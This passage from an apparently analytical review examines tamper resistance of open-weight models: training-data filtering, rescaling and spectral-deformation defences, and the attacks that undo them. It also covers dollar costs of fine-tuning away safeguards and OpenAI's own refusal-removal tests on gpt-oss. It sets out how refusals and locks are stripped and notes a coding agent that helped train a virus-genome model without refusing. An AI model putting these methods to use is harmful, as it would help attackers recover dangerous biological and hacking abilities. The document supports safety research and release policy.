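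Much of this disagreement is about units. Glarou and Jaggi found that recovery after document filtering took 0.13 million tokens for a model with 113 million parameters and 0.10 million for one with 1.03 billion, so resistance fell slightly when measured in tokens. Measured in compute, it rose about sevenfold (1,030 × 0.10 compared with 113 × 0.13), because training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. Measured as a share of the original training, it fell about twelvefold, because the larger model needed slightly fewer tokens for recovery but had originally been trained on nine times as many (Glarou and Jaggi used about 20 per parameter).

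Measured in tokens, DETER's resistance grows from 0.39 million to 2.09 million over the same model sizes, but as a share of the original training it falls from about 0.017% to 0.010%. The training schedule also matters. Maiwald and colleagues gave protein models of every size the same amount of training text and found that the share needed for recovery rose with size.

The absolute amount of text and compute is the more useful measure for a release decision, because an attacker has to obtain that amount. The share of the original training helps in judging whether an attacker would do better to train a model from scratch.

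Filtering may also become harder as models grow. Shilov and colleagues cite data-poisoning research in which the number of harmful documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models get larger. If the same holds for dangerous knowledge, a filter that misses 1% of dangerous documents becomes less adequate as the training data expands. With SGTM, leakage from missed documents fell as models grew, but the largest model had only 64 million parameters.

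None of these trends covers models as large as the ones that now matter most. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reported in October that the Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. That is more than 400 times the size of the Deep Ignorance models. A model that large might also infer some of the missing facts from the general science it retains, which small models are poor at.

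### Knowledge, tendencies and entangled skills

Filtering seems best suited to specialist knowledge. The details of how to modify a particular virus appear in relatively few documents, which share a recognizable vocabulary, so a filter can find most of them. A model trained without those documents can't easily learn the details from other text, so an attacker has to supply the material.

Results for toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests are much less encouraging. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained without toxic or harmful text, and then given safety training, were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than unfiltered ones. When they attacked the models from one of these studies with fine-tuning, the filtered versions didn't consistently resist better. They hypothesize that filtering helps less here because these behaviors don't require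 precise knowledge. A model can be rude or compliant using words it learned from harmless text, and a few examples are enough to show it what the attacker wants. A model may even need to have seen harmful text to recognize what it should refuse.

Computer security is a harder case, because finding a flaw in a program draws on the same skills as writing and repairing one. For example, Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and from its tasks for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but wanted to keep the model's general programming ability. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), the model scored 81% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures.

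Moonshot's comparison with an unmitigated version is more than most developers have offered, and it shows that filtering had an effect. But the filtered model still outperformed its predecessor at this kind of attack. Filtering more would probably remove material that also teaches ordinary programming, which is much of what customers want from such a model. The 81% score is also for the model as trained, so it doesn't show how quickly fine-tuning would restore the remaining 9.5 points.

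## Mathematical guarantees and their limits

The filtered Deep Ignorance models stayed behind their unfiltered twin through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, but a different attack might have caught up much sooner. A certificate would settle such doubts. It is a mathematical proof that every attack in a stated class needs at least a stated effort, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. (A cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model is a separate matter, because it covers the training and not what an attacker does later.)

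Researchers can already certify small models against attackers with limited access. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) does this for data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts part of the training data. In one experiment on a retinal scan classifier, the method computes a minimum accuracy that holds as long as the attacker controls no more than a given share of each training batch, up to 10%. The guaranteed accuracy falls as that share grows. Someone who has downloaded a language model controls all of the data and the rest of the training process, so a certificate for open weights has to cover far more.

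### Recovery time and the fastest attack

Rosati and colleagues, in their October 2026 paper on removing information, define what such a certificate would have to bound. For released weights *θ* and an attack *A*, the recovery time *τ(θ; A)* is the number of updates until the model's average error on the attacker's data falls to a threshold *ε*. A certificate is a number *B*, calculated from some property of the released model, such that

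*B* ≤ *τ(θ; A)* for every attack *A* in the class.

If three attacks take 40, 300 and 5,000 updates, *B* can be at most 40. A value of 1 provides no assurance, since every attack needs at least one update. The definition counts only updates, so anything the attacker does to the weights before training goes uncounted unless the certificate accounts for it separately.

### Why missing information gives no guarantee

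Using models small enough to check by hand, Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker does not always need many updates to teach a model a subject it holds no information about. The information left in a model, which Deeb and Roger used to separate hidden knowledge from absent knowledge, therefore does not by itself determine *B*.

Suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*, and outputs *a·b·x*, where *x* is either 1 or −1 and the right answer is *x*. The developer releases it with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, so it outputs 0 for every input, and its outputs contain no information about the right answers. Its error is ½(*ab* − 1)², or 0.5. An attacker then trains *a* with a step size of 1. The slope of the error with respect to *a* is *b*(*ab* − 1) = −1, so one update moves *a* from 0 to 1 and reduces the error to zero.

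The developer could rewrite this model before release by multiplying *a* by 10 and dividing *b* by 10. This gives *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.1. The output is still 0 for every input, but the slope is now only −0.1. The first update moves *a* to 0.1, which brings *ab* to 0.01, and each further update closes 1% of the remaining gap. It takes 195 updates to bring the error below 0.01. The two versions behave identically and neither contains any information, yet the rewritten one takes 195 times as many updates to train. The attacker can restore the original speed by reversing the rewrite or by raising the step size from 1 to 100.

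A certificate based only on information would have to assign both versions the same *B*, and that *B* can't exceed one update. Large networks allow many rewrites of this kind. If *g(θ)* stands for a rewritten version of the weights, any such certificate must satisfy

*B* ≤ the smallest *τ(g(θ); A)* over all rewrites *g*.

This bound could still be useful if every version of a model were slow to train, but the example shows that an absence of information doesn't make them all slow.

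Recovery time can also change while all the information stays in the weights. Rosati and colleagues consider a model with a single weight, trained on one harmful example labeled 1 or −1 and on safe examples labeled 0. Suppose there are nine safe examples and the step size is 0.5. If the harmful example comes last, the weight ends at 0.5 or −0.5. If it comes first, the nine later updates shrink the weight to about 0.001 or −0.001. The sign gives the label exactly in both cases, but retraining to an error of 0.01 takes two updates if the harmful example came last and three if it came first. The difference is small, but it shows that the amount of information doesn't determine the recovery time.

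The same thing happened with a small trainable part attached to Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. The part was set up so that it initially revealed nothing about the topics of news articles. At the original scale, a single update typically brought accuracy to 70%. When one fixed set of weights was scaled down to 2% of its original size, reaching 70% took 306 updates, and at 1.5% no run reached it within 500. Raising the step size to match would have restored the original fast training exactly.

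Rosati and colleagues also ran an experiment that accounted for step size, using the very small model BERT-Tiny. They scrambled what the model had learned about two news categories, then retrained it with and without a rescaling, using the best of three step sizes each time. With the rescaling, recovery took 25 updates instead of 280. However, both versions did best at the largest step size tried, so the version without rescaling might have recovered faster at an even larger one. The comparison also used a single random seed.

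### Rescaling the Deep Ignorance models

The paper's most important experiment uses the Deep Ignorance models. Language models compare tokens by multiplying queries by keys, two sets of numbers computed with separate weight matrices. Only the products affect the output, so Rosati and colleagues could multiply every query matrix by a factor *α* and divide every key matrix by *α* without changing any answer. This takes one pass over the weights and requires no data or training.

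They then fine-tuned the strong-filter and unfiltered models on 1,173 of the 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions, keeping 100 for the exam. Each attack made 293 updates on four questions each, covering nearly every training question once. They repeated each attack with three seeds.

| Model | *α* | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Updates to reach 60% in training (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
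| Unfiltered, as released | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, slowed | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered, as released | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, sped up | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

On the training questions, the rescaled filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one. Even the unfiltered model, when slowed, took longer to reach 60% than the filtered model did. Rosati and colleagues conclude in their introduction that the earlier results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization", meaning the particular way the weights represent the model, but they later limit this conclusion to "these runs and budget".

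The narrower conclusion is right, because Rosati and colleagues never rescaled the unfiltered model to speed it up. They ran it only as released and in a slowed form, although their own argument requires comparing each model at its fastest. The experiment doesn't rule out that rescaling would also speed up the unfiltered model, which could reopen the gap.

The held-out questions also show a smaller effect than the training questions. As released, the filtered model ended 14.7 points behind the unfiltered one. Rescaling closed about three fifths of that gap, leaving 6.0 points. Each score has a random error of about five points because the exam has only 100 questions, so the remaining gap could be real or noise. Repeating the attack with new seeds doesn't reduce this error because the questions stay the same.

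The attack also differs in almost every respect from O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning on biology papers. Training on the test's own questions teaches a model the test format as well as biology, and the pool included the guessable questions. O'Brien and colleagues calculate that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the full test. The slowed unfiltered model and the unscaled filtered model both finished below that, so the difference between their scores is weak evidence of what either had learned. But the rescaled filtered model reached 54.0%, about the unfiltered model's score when O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it, after training on only 1,172 questions, which shows low resistance to an attacker who has such questions.

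All four conditions used the same step size and plain gradient descent, which people seldom use to fine-tune language models. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, plain gradient descent was the algorithm that recovered nothing from any model. The usual choice is AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so rescaling may not help it by the same amount. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier AdamW test of the same filtered model. At one learning rate, the model still scored only 47.6% on WMDP-Bio after 510 updates, but at three times that rate it passed 60% after about 126. At the higher rate, passing 60% took about 66 updates against TAR and 23 against RMU, though those defenses protected a different model. The table gives no result for the unfiltered twin.

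Other filtering experiments did tune the learning rate. Rathi and Radford chose, for each model, the rate that undid the safeguard in the fewest steps, and Glarou and Jaggi tuned both the rate and its schedule. Tuning guards against the simplest error, in which a model looks resistant only because the learning rate suits it badly. It doesn't replace a rescaling test, because rescaling changes how fast parts of the network learn relative to each other, which a single global rate can't do.

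The rescaling experiment is therefore good evidence that slow recovery alone doesn't prove that knowledge is missing, since a developer could produce a similar delay by rescaling an unfiltered model. It is weak evidence that filtering contributes nothing, and to test that, someone would have to give both models the same range of rescalings and learning rates, train them on O'Brien and colleagues' biology papers, and leave the guessable questions out of the exam. Rosati and colleagues write that their proof limits what information removal can certify, and that filtering and unlearning may still slow an attack.

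### Making training unstable on purpose

If the way the weights represent a model affects how fast it learns, a developer can try to choose a representation that makes it learn slowly. Spectral deformation is based on this idea. Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues proposed it in *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation* as a lock on all further training. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* develops the theory and tests the method.

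It relies on curvature, which measures how quickly the slope of the error changes as the weights move. Where curvature is high, a large update overshoots, the next one overshoots further, and training diverges. Consider an error of

½(10,000·*u*² + (*v* − 1)²),

where the attacker wants to move *v* from 0 to 1. Without the first term, one update with step size 1 would be enough. With it, any step size above 0.0002 makes *u* grow without limit. At a safe step size of 0.0001, *v* closes only 0.01% of its remaining gap per update, and the attacker needs about 19,600 updates to bring the error down to 0.01.

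To raise the curvature of a real model, the developer multiplies the largest singular values of a few layers by a large number *α*. Singular values are the factors by which a weight matrix can stretch its input. An extra layer next to each modified layer cancels the change, so the model's answers stay the same. For gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's smaller open-weight model, changing ten layers takes under 15 seconds. Rosati and colleagues prove a lower limit on curvature that grows with these singular values, as long as the neighboring layers don't happen to cancel the effect.

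That theorem is about curvature, and the step from curvature to recovery time is weaker than a certificate requires. For the best method that uses only slopes, the classical result is that

√(2*Ld*²/*ε*) − 1

updates are enough in well-behaved cases, where *L* is the curvature limit and *d* the distance the weights have to travel. Raising *L* takes away the attacker's assurance of finishing quickly. It doesn't prove that every attack on a given model must be slow. In the later paper on information, Rosati and colleagues draw this distinction themselves: a resistance certificate has to limit how much progress an attack can make, while a recovery bound shows only how many steps suffice.

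In experiments, spectral deformation was nevertheless very effective against ordinary training. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues applied it to a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned biology. Without the deformation, the model passed 60% on WMDP-Bio after 20 to 120 updates, depending on the learning rate. With *α* = 10,000, training diverged at all five learning rates and all three seeds, and scores stayed near 20%. The deformation hardly changed the model's general knowledge scores before the attack, even at *α* = 1 billion.

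Too small a deformation strength *α* can help the attacker. In a test that fine-tuned Llama on harmful answers, the undeformed model took 293 updates to reach the harm threshold at the lowest learning rate. Setting *α* to 1,000 cut this to 33, although at least one of the three runs diverged. Only *α* = 1 million made every run diverge at every learning rate in this test. A developer who uses the method therefore has to test the chosen *α*, so the guarantee again depends partly on experiments.

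### What an informed attacker can do

The simplest countermeasure is to multiply each deformed layer by the layer that cancels it, which merges the two and restores the original matrix. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this and don't try to hide the change, because they also found an attack that works on any method of this type. Choi's *Secret Coordinates* explores keeping the rewrite secret, so that only someone with the key can edit the model with little compute. So far Choi has proved a difference in compute for only one kind of edit to a two-layer linear model.

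The general attack splits each layer into *k* layers, which reduces a multiplier *M* to its *k*-th root. With *M* = 1 million, adding one layer reduces the multiplier to 1,000 per layer, and adding two reduces it to 100. In a test on one layer of the Llama model, training still diverged with one added layer but reached 60% after 100 updates with two. For a multiplier of 1 billion, three added layers were enough. The defender can freely raise *α* a thousandfold, but the attacker can offset the increase by adding a layer or two.

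The attack takes more memory and time when the developer deforms every layer. Deforming SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters, more than doubled its size. Undoing the deformation then required about four times as many parameters for *α* = 100,000 and ten times as many for *α* = 10 million. In the latter case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per update from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. These increases might stop a casual user with an old laptop, but not a professional team.

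Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also prove that, under common assumptions about neural networks, a developer can raise curvature without limit only through the weight matrices. Every defense that works by raising curvature this way is therefore open to the same attack. The researchers use earlier theory and experiments to set aside two other ways to slow training: trapping the model in a poor solution and moving its weights far from a harmful one. The proof itself doesn't rule these out completely.

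Even if a safeguard fully prevented attackers from modifying a model's weights, other attacks would remain possible. *Undistillable Open Language Models with Teacher Scrambling* points out that an attacker can distill the protected model, i.e. train a new one to imitate it, and then modify the copy. Attackers can also change prompts or activations without any training, and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tested attacks of this kind.

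Spectral deformation is more useful where nobody is trying to defeat it. A company couldn't accidentally weaken a deformed model's refusals, because the fine-tuning would fail first. But the method blocks training on any subject, so fine-tuning on harmless business data would fail too, and the freedom to fine-tune is one of the main reasons to choose an open-weight model.

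## What an attack costs in computing, money, data and skill

No one has yet proved a useful lower limit on the effort needed to retrain a real language model, so developers report the effort their own tests took, usually in training steps. The tester decides how much text goes into each step. In the main attack on the Deep Ignorance models, O'Brien and colleagues used at most 32,768 tokens per step (16 × 2,048). Maiwald and colleagues used 262,144 when they retrained protein models. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) used about 3.1 million (768 × 4,096) on a DNA model. With steps that large, the 305 million tokens of the 10,000-step Deep Ignorance attack would fit into 97 steps.

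### From steps to dollars

The amount of computing is a better unit. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, so an attack on a model with *N* parameters that uses *D* tokens needs roughly

*C* ≈ 6 · *N* · *D*

operations. For the Deep Ignorance attack this is 6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million, or 12.6 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations). An H100, the Nvidia chip that people commonly rent for such work, can do 989 trillion operations per second at the usual precision. Maiwald and colleagues assume that training achieves 34% of this and that an hour costs $4. The attack then takes 10.4 hours on one chip and costs $42.

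Maiwald and colleagues get a similar figure from the running time. O'Brien and colleagues report that their attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. If that covers all four runs, a single run takes somewhat under 10 chip-hours, or about $50 at $5 per chip-hour. If each run took 17 hours, it would cost $170. The first reading fits the calculation better, because the second would mean the chips worked at only about 10% of their peak speed.

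The attack used 0.055% as many tokens as the model's pretraining. At the same rates, pretraining the model from scratch would cost about $75,000, so no safeguard could make an attacker spend more than that.

The same conversion works for other experiments with filtered training data and related methods. The table gives the cost of matching the unfiltered model, using each study's own criterion for a match.

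| Safeguard | Parameters | Fine-tuning text | Computing (exaFLOPs) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETER (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1.03 billion | 2.09 million tokens | 0.013 | 4 cents |
| SGTM (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million | 92 million tokens | 0.14 | 46 cents |
| Filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | more than 305 million tokens | more than 12.6 | more than $42 |
| Filtering, protein model (Maiwald and colleagues) | 3 billion | 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens | 14 to 24 | $47 to $79 |

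The lowest prices are partly due to the models being small. Undoing SGTM with the same amount of text would cost about $13 on a model with 6.9 billion parameters. But none of these sums would deter a serious attacker.

The conversion also requires the length of each example, which the imagined model card left out of its claim about 2,000 steps of 64 examples each. For a model with 8 billion parameters, one attempt would cost about $10 and all 50 attempts about $520 if each example had 512 tokens. With 2,048 tokens per example, all 50 would cost about $2,100.

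### What it costs to restore a protein model

Maiwald and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of how the resources an attack needs change with model size. They trained protein language models, which learn to predict hidden amino acids in a protein's sequence. The models came in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and each was trained on about 315 billion tokens. At each size, they trained one model on unfiltered data and several on filtered data. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from other organisms, which made up 4.8% of the sequences.

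Filtering affected the larger models more. Leaving out all viral proteins lowered the correlation between the 3-billion-parameter model's predictions and laboratory measurements of viral mutations by 0.124 on average, and barely changed its results on non-viral proteins. The smallest models had learned so little about viral mutations that filtering made no significant difference to their viral results.

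The attack trained the filtered models for up to 5,000 steps on the 434,907 viral proteins that the filter had removed. A model counted as recovered once it matched the unfiltered model of the same size.

| Parameters | Sequence prediction (exaFLOPs) | Cost | Mutation prediction (exaFLOPs) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | $1 to $1.50 | under 0.15 | under $0.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | $14 to $15 | 0.6 to 1.2 | $2 to $4 |
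| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | $47 to $79 | 4.8 to 7.1 | $16 to $23 |

The figures are ranges because the testers scored the models only at intervals. The sequence-prediction figures are for the group of viral proteins on which performance was hardest to restore, mostly proteins from viruses that infect bacteria. On proteins from pathogens on biosecurity control lists, the 650-million-parameter model recovered with 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs of computing, or $4 to $6. The headline price therefore overstates what an attacker interested in those pathogens would pay.

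The computing needed for an attack clearly rises with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. Each token takes 4.1 times as much computing in the 3-billion-parameter model as in the 650-million one. That alone would raise the total from 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs to about 17–19, in the middle of the measured range. So the experiment shows that the attack needed two to four times as much text at 650 million parameters as at 150 million, but it doesn't show a further increase at 3 billion.

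To test whether the attack had restored the underlying ability or only the scores, Maiwald and colleagues trained the recovered and the unfiltered 3-billion-parameter models further on measured mutation effects. On viral data held back from that training, the two models scored within 0.001 of each other. Training the filtered model only on non-viral measurements, which the filter had never excluded, closed 63% of its original gap on viral mutations. An attacker with no viral data could therefore recover part of the ability.

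The study tested one kind of attack, with one training run per model, and cheaper attacks may exist. Its cost figures don't include the work of finding and preparing the data.

### Evo 2 and the reach of the data

Evo 2 is a DNA model whose training data left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include plants, animals and humans. Black and colleagues fine-tuned its 7-billion-parameter version on the genomes of 110 harmful human viruses, using four H100 GPUs. They measured perplexity, which would be 4 for a model that guessed evenly among the four letters of DNA. On 12 viruses kept out of training, median perplexity fell from 3.83 to 3.55. A control model trained on viruses that infect bacteria reached 3.73, and the difference between the two models was not statistically significant.

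The fine-tuned model also became slightly better than chance at telling which mutations help an unseen virus escape antibodies. It scored 0.59, where chance is 0.5 and a specialized tool gets 0.8. The recovery is partial at most, and nobody knows how much of the lost ability came back because, as Maiwald and colleagues point out, there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested how closely the attacker's data must match the target. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on other species in a virus's genus, withholding the target species itself. After 50 steps, which took 0.72 H100-hours (about $3), the model predicted the withheld species as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training data. When they withheld a whole genus, the attack did much worse. In one virus family,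 1,000 steps lowered perplexity on the withheld genus by about 20%, and in another, 2,000 steps had no significant effect.

A 2,000-step run took 28.9 H100-hours, or about $116. On a broader set of viruses, a run of that length raised the correlation with measured mutation effects from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a model whose developers hadn't filtered out viruses. For Evo 2, sequences from the right genus seem to matter more than a larger computing budget.

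### Data as the bottleneck

O'Brien and colleagues reach a similar view of language models. They argue that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the code and skill to run thousands, and that the extra steps cost very little. They expect good data to be the obstacle, and estimate that collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take considerable expert time. As evidence, they cite the WMDP datasets and tests, which cost over $200,000 to make.

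That is a rough guide at best. The $200,000 also paid for experts to write exam questions, while the attack used existing scientific papers. On the other hand, WMDP is a harmless stand-in, and dangerous instructions may be harder to find or impossible to buy. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to the harm it would enable.

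Getting data is less of an obstacle for biological sequences, because most of the relevant data is already public. It could still be a large obstacle where the data doesn't exist yet. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, compares the cost of training AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, with the cost of producing its data. Training it would have cost about $1 million at 2021 prices. The public database of protein structures it learned from took decades of laboratory work and cost about $12 billion. A developer whose claim depends on scarce data should name the data and state who can get it.

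### Skill, failed attempts and coding agents

The prices above are for successful runs. An attacker who pays *c* per attempt and succeeds with probability *p* will spend *c*/*p* on average to succeed. TamperBench makes 40 attempts to find good settings for each fine-tuning attack, and 40 attacks of the size used on Deep Ignorance would cost about $1,700. A sensible attacker would spend less, because they can stop bad runs early.

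Mistakes add to the cost of an attack. In March 2026, Kamile Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, repeated the Evo 2 experiment with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Righetti and colleagues, this took one weekend and about $760 in computing. The agent found that the original researchers had withheld their dataset, and assembled a similar one from public sources. It never refused or asked about the purpose of the work. One training run of about eight hours produced nothing useful because the agent had failed to remove a faulty sequence it had found earlier. The final model's median perplexity on unseen viruses was 3.09, down from 3.60, but with so few test viruses this drop was not statistically significant either.

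The original experiment had taken an expert several weeks, but the two efforts aren't directly comparable, because Lukosiute already knew how to train models and had training code that other researchers had published since. No control group worked without the agent. The case does show that this attack didn't require knowledge of biology, and it suggests that such attacks may soon not require skill in machine learning either. Righetti and colleagues expect agents to automate attacks like the ones that broke TAR and RepNoise. The essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* concludes that, once an attacker has a capable agent, a safeguard can do little more than increase the resources an attack requires.

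The hourly price of renting an H100 has risen over the past year. The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply* puts one-year rentals at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. By mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), customers were paying $2.74, and the median advertised price was $3.53. These prices are for different kinds of contract, so they are only roughly comparable. The increase hardly matters for the attacks described here, since the Deep Ignorance run would cost $18 at the lowest of these prices and $37 at the highest.

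Over longer periods, better chips and software have outweighed such swings. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2 could now cost as little as $50,000, about a twentieth of the 2021 cost. They compare one company's list price with typical rental prices from others, so the actual drop may be smaller.

### Three attackers

Suppose that a hobbyist has $100 for computing and a free weekend, a small skilled team has $5,000 and a month, and a funded group has $1 million, a year and its own specialists. The sums are illustrative, though OpenAI also assumed a seven-figure budget when it attacked its own gpt-oss. At $4 an hour, each could train a model of Deep Ignorance's size on this much text:

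| Attacker | Tokens | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 0.73 billion | 24,000 steps of the Deep Ignorance attack |
| Skilled team | 36 billion | 120 complete Deep Ignorance attacks |
| Funded group | 7.3 trillion | 13 times the model's whole pretraining |

The hobbyist can defeat ordinary unlearning, since ten text samples can undo most of it. The hobbyist can also defeat TAR, which LoRA attacks broke within 500 steps. Even with 64 examples of 512 tokens in each step, 500 steps on TAR's 8-billion-parameter model cost less than $3. Defeating the filtering in the protein models costs the hobbyist at most $79.

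The Deep Ignorance result remains true as stated, but it covers less than half of the 24,000 steps that the hobbyist can pay for. The published curves don't show whether the filtered model would still be behind after that many. Evo 2's filter holds up better in one respect, because a hobbyist without data from the right genus may gain little from the spending, judging by the two virus families that Wei and colleagues tried.

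Spectral deformation would probably stop a hobbyist who runs standard training software and gives up when it fails. The skilled team could undo it by adding extra layers, and a good coding agent might do this for the hobbyist.

No safeguard on a model of this size can stop the funded group, which can easily afford the $75,000 for a replacement. Tamper resistance can only matter against such a group when the model is much larger. Forkast reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, whose weights became public in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and fills about 1.56 terabytes. Holding it in memory would take twenty H100s, which rules out the hobbyist with one rented chip. But training it on 305 million tokens would cost at most about $17,000, and probably much less, because a model of its type uses only some of its parameters for each token. The funded group could easily afford that, and nobody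 has shown that filtering would make such a model need more than 305 million tokens.

### Choosing a budget and an expiry date

A developer should base the attack budget on who could cause the harm in question, not on how long the safeguard lasted in tests. For open weights, this usually means the best-resourced attacker who might share the modified model. A hobbyist's budget is appropriate only if the claim is about casual misuse and the developer has reason to think that nobody more capable will publish a modified version.

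The budget should cover the whole attack, including failed runs, data and labor. Computing is best stated in exaFLOPs and data in tokens, because these quantities don't change with market prices. The number of attempts and the tools the testers used, such as coding agents, should be listed too. A dollar figure can follow, with its date and the hourly price used to calculate it.

Any such claim weakens with time. If the cost of an attack is *C* today and halves every *h* years, it drops to the attacker's budget *B* after

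*t* = *h* · log₂(*C*/*B*)

years. Suppose breaking a safeguard costs $1 million and the developer wants it to hold against anyone with $100,000. The AlphaFold estimates imply a halving about every 1.1 years, so the claim would expire in a little under four years. The past year's chip prices show that the decline isn't steady, so a developer would do well to work out the date for a fast and a slow decline and use the earlier one.

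A claim should end at once, even before any expiry date, if someone finds an attack that takes less money or computing, publishes data that had been scarce, or builds an agent that can do work the claim assumed only experts could do. Righetti and colleagues warn that protections that rely on the difficulty of programming "may have a limited shelf life".

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after release, so the developer has to decide beforehand whether the model would still be dangerous when the claim about its safeguards expires. If attackers could get the same help from other public models by then, the expiry adds little risk. If not, the safeguard only postpones the harm, and the developer has to explain, when justifying the release, what will have changed in the meantime.

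## Worst-case testing before the release of gpt-oss

A developer can also publish a model without claiming that its safeguards will last. The developer instead assumes someone will remove them, carries out the attack itself before release, and measures how dangerous the model becomes. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests on the larger model in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* and call the method malicious fine-tuning (MFT).

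Let *h(A)* be the model's dangerous ability after an attack *A*. The developer has to show that

*h(A)* < *K* for every attack *A* that costs no more than *B*,

where *K* is the level at which the model would be too dangerous to publish. A strong safeguard could make this true, but so could a model that is too weak to be dangerous whatever anyone does to it. OpenAI's case for release rests on the model's weakness. As in any attack test, the highest score the testers find is only a lower limit.

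### The attacker and the training

Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker who understands machine learning, has good software for reinforcement learning, can collect specialist data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They also assume that this attacker couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The main obstacle has to be a lack of skill, because the budget might be enough. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, which would cost $8.4 million at $4 an hour. Wallace and colleagues don't report what their own attack cost, so readers can't tell how much of the assumed budget it used.

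OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing, using an extra stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. This brought its refusal rate close to 0% and left its general science scores intact. The extra stage undid OpenAI's latest safety training, which had been used on gpt-oss, with only mild tuning.

For biology, the researchers trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist tasks from public and internal collections. They added exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, because the model had lagged furthest behind experts on this in early tests. The training data included the WMDP biology questions, so WMDP-Bio could no longer serve as a test. For cybersecurity, they trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable software. Both efforts used OpenAI's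 training software for its own reasoning models, which is probably better than what most attackers have.

### Results in biology

Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks, OpenAI rates a model's biological capability "High" if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3, one of its hosted models, below that level. Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, human experts, and three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

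| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | about 20% | above | below | no clear difference from any of the three |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% for the experts' most common answers, 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile | between the two | one point above | about level with Kimi K2 |
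| Errors in published protocols | 54%, median 42% | below both | below | slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% at the 80th percentile | below | below | clearly above all three |

The released model scored zero on the long answers because it refused every question, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts. The model card ranks o3 first on tacit knowledge as well, perhaps because the study tested a slightly earlier version of gpt-oss.

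SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, took part in four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The model card puts gpt-oss below o3 in "overall reliability and depth", but the card describes a wider assessment that included design tasks and manual red-teaming, so the two accounts don't necessarily conflict.

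These results place the worst case close to o3, and slightly below it on most tests. This offers limited reassurance, because in July 2025 OpenAI had already treated its next major product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

### Results in cybersecurity

The cybersecurity training barely improved the model's performance. On professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned model's slight gain was within the margin of error, and it scored three percentage points below o3. Wallace and colleagues also tested models on five emulated computer networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack, and no model succeeded in any of them unaided.

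The researchers tried several other ways to raise the model's score, such as fine-tuning it on another model's successful solutions, and none added more than four points. Retrying helps, but by their estimate the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws might accept that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

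The paper explains this result by noting that the original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It attributes most failures to general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and giving up too early. A better general-purpose model would have fewer of these problems without any malicious training, so the finding is weak evidence about later models.

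### How the results supported release

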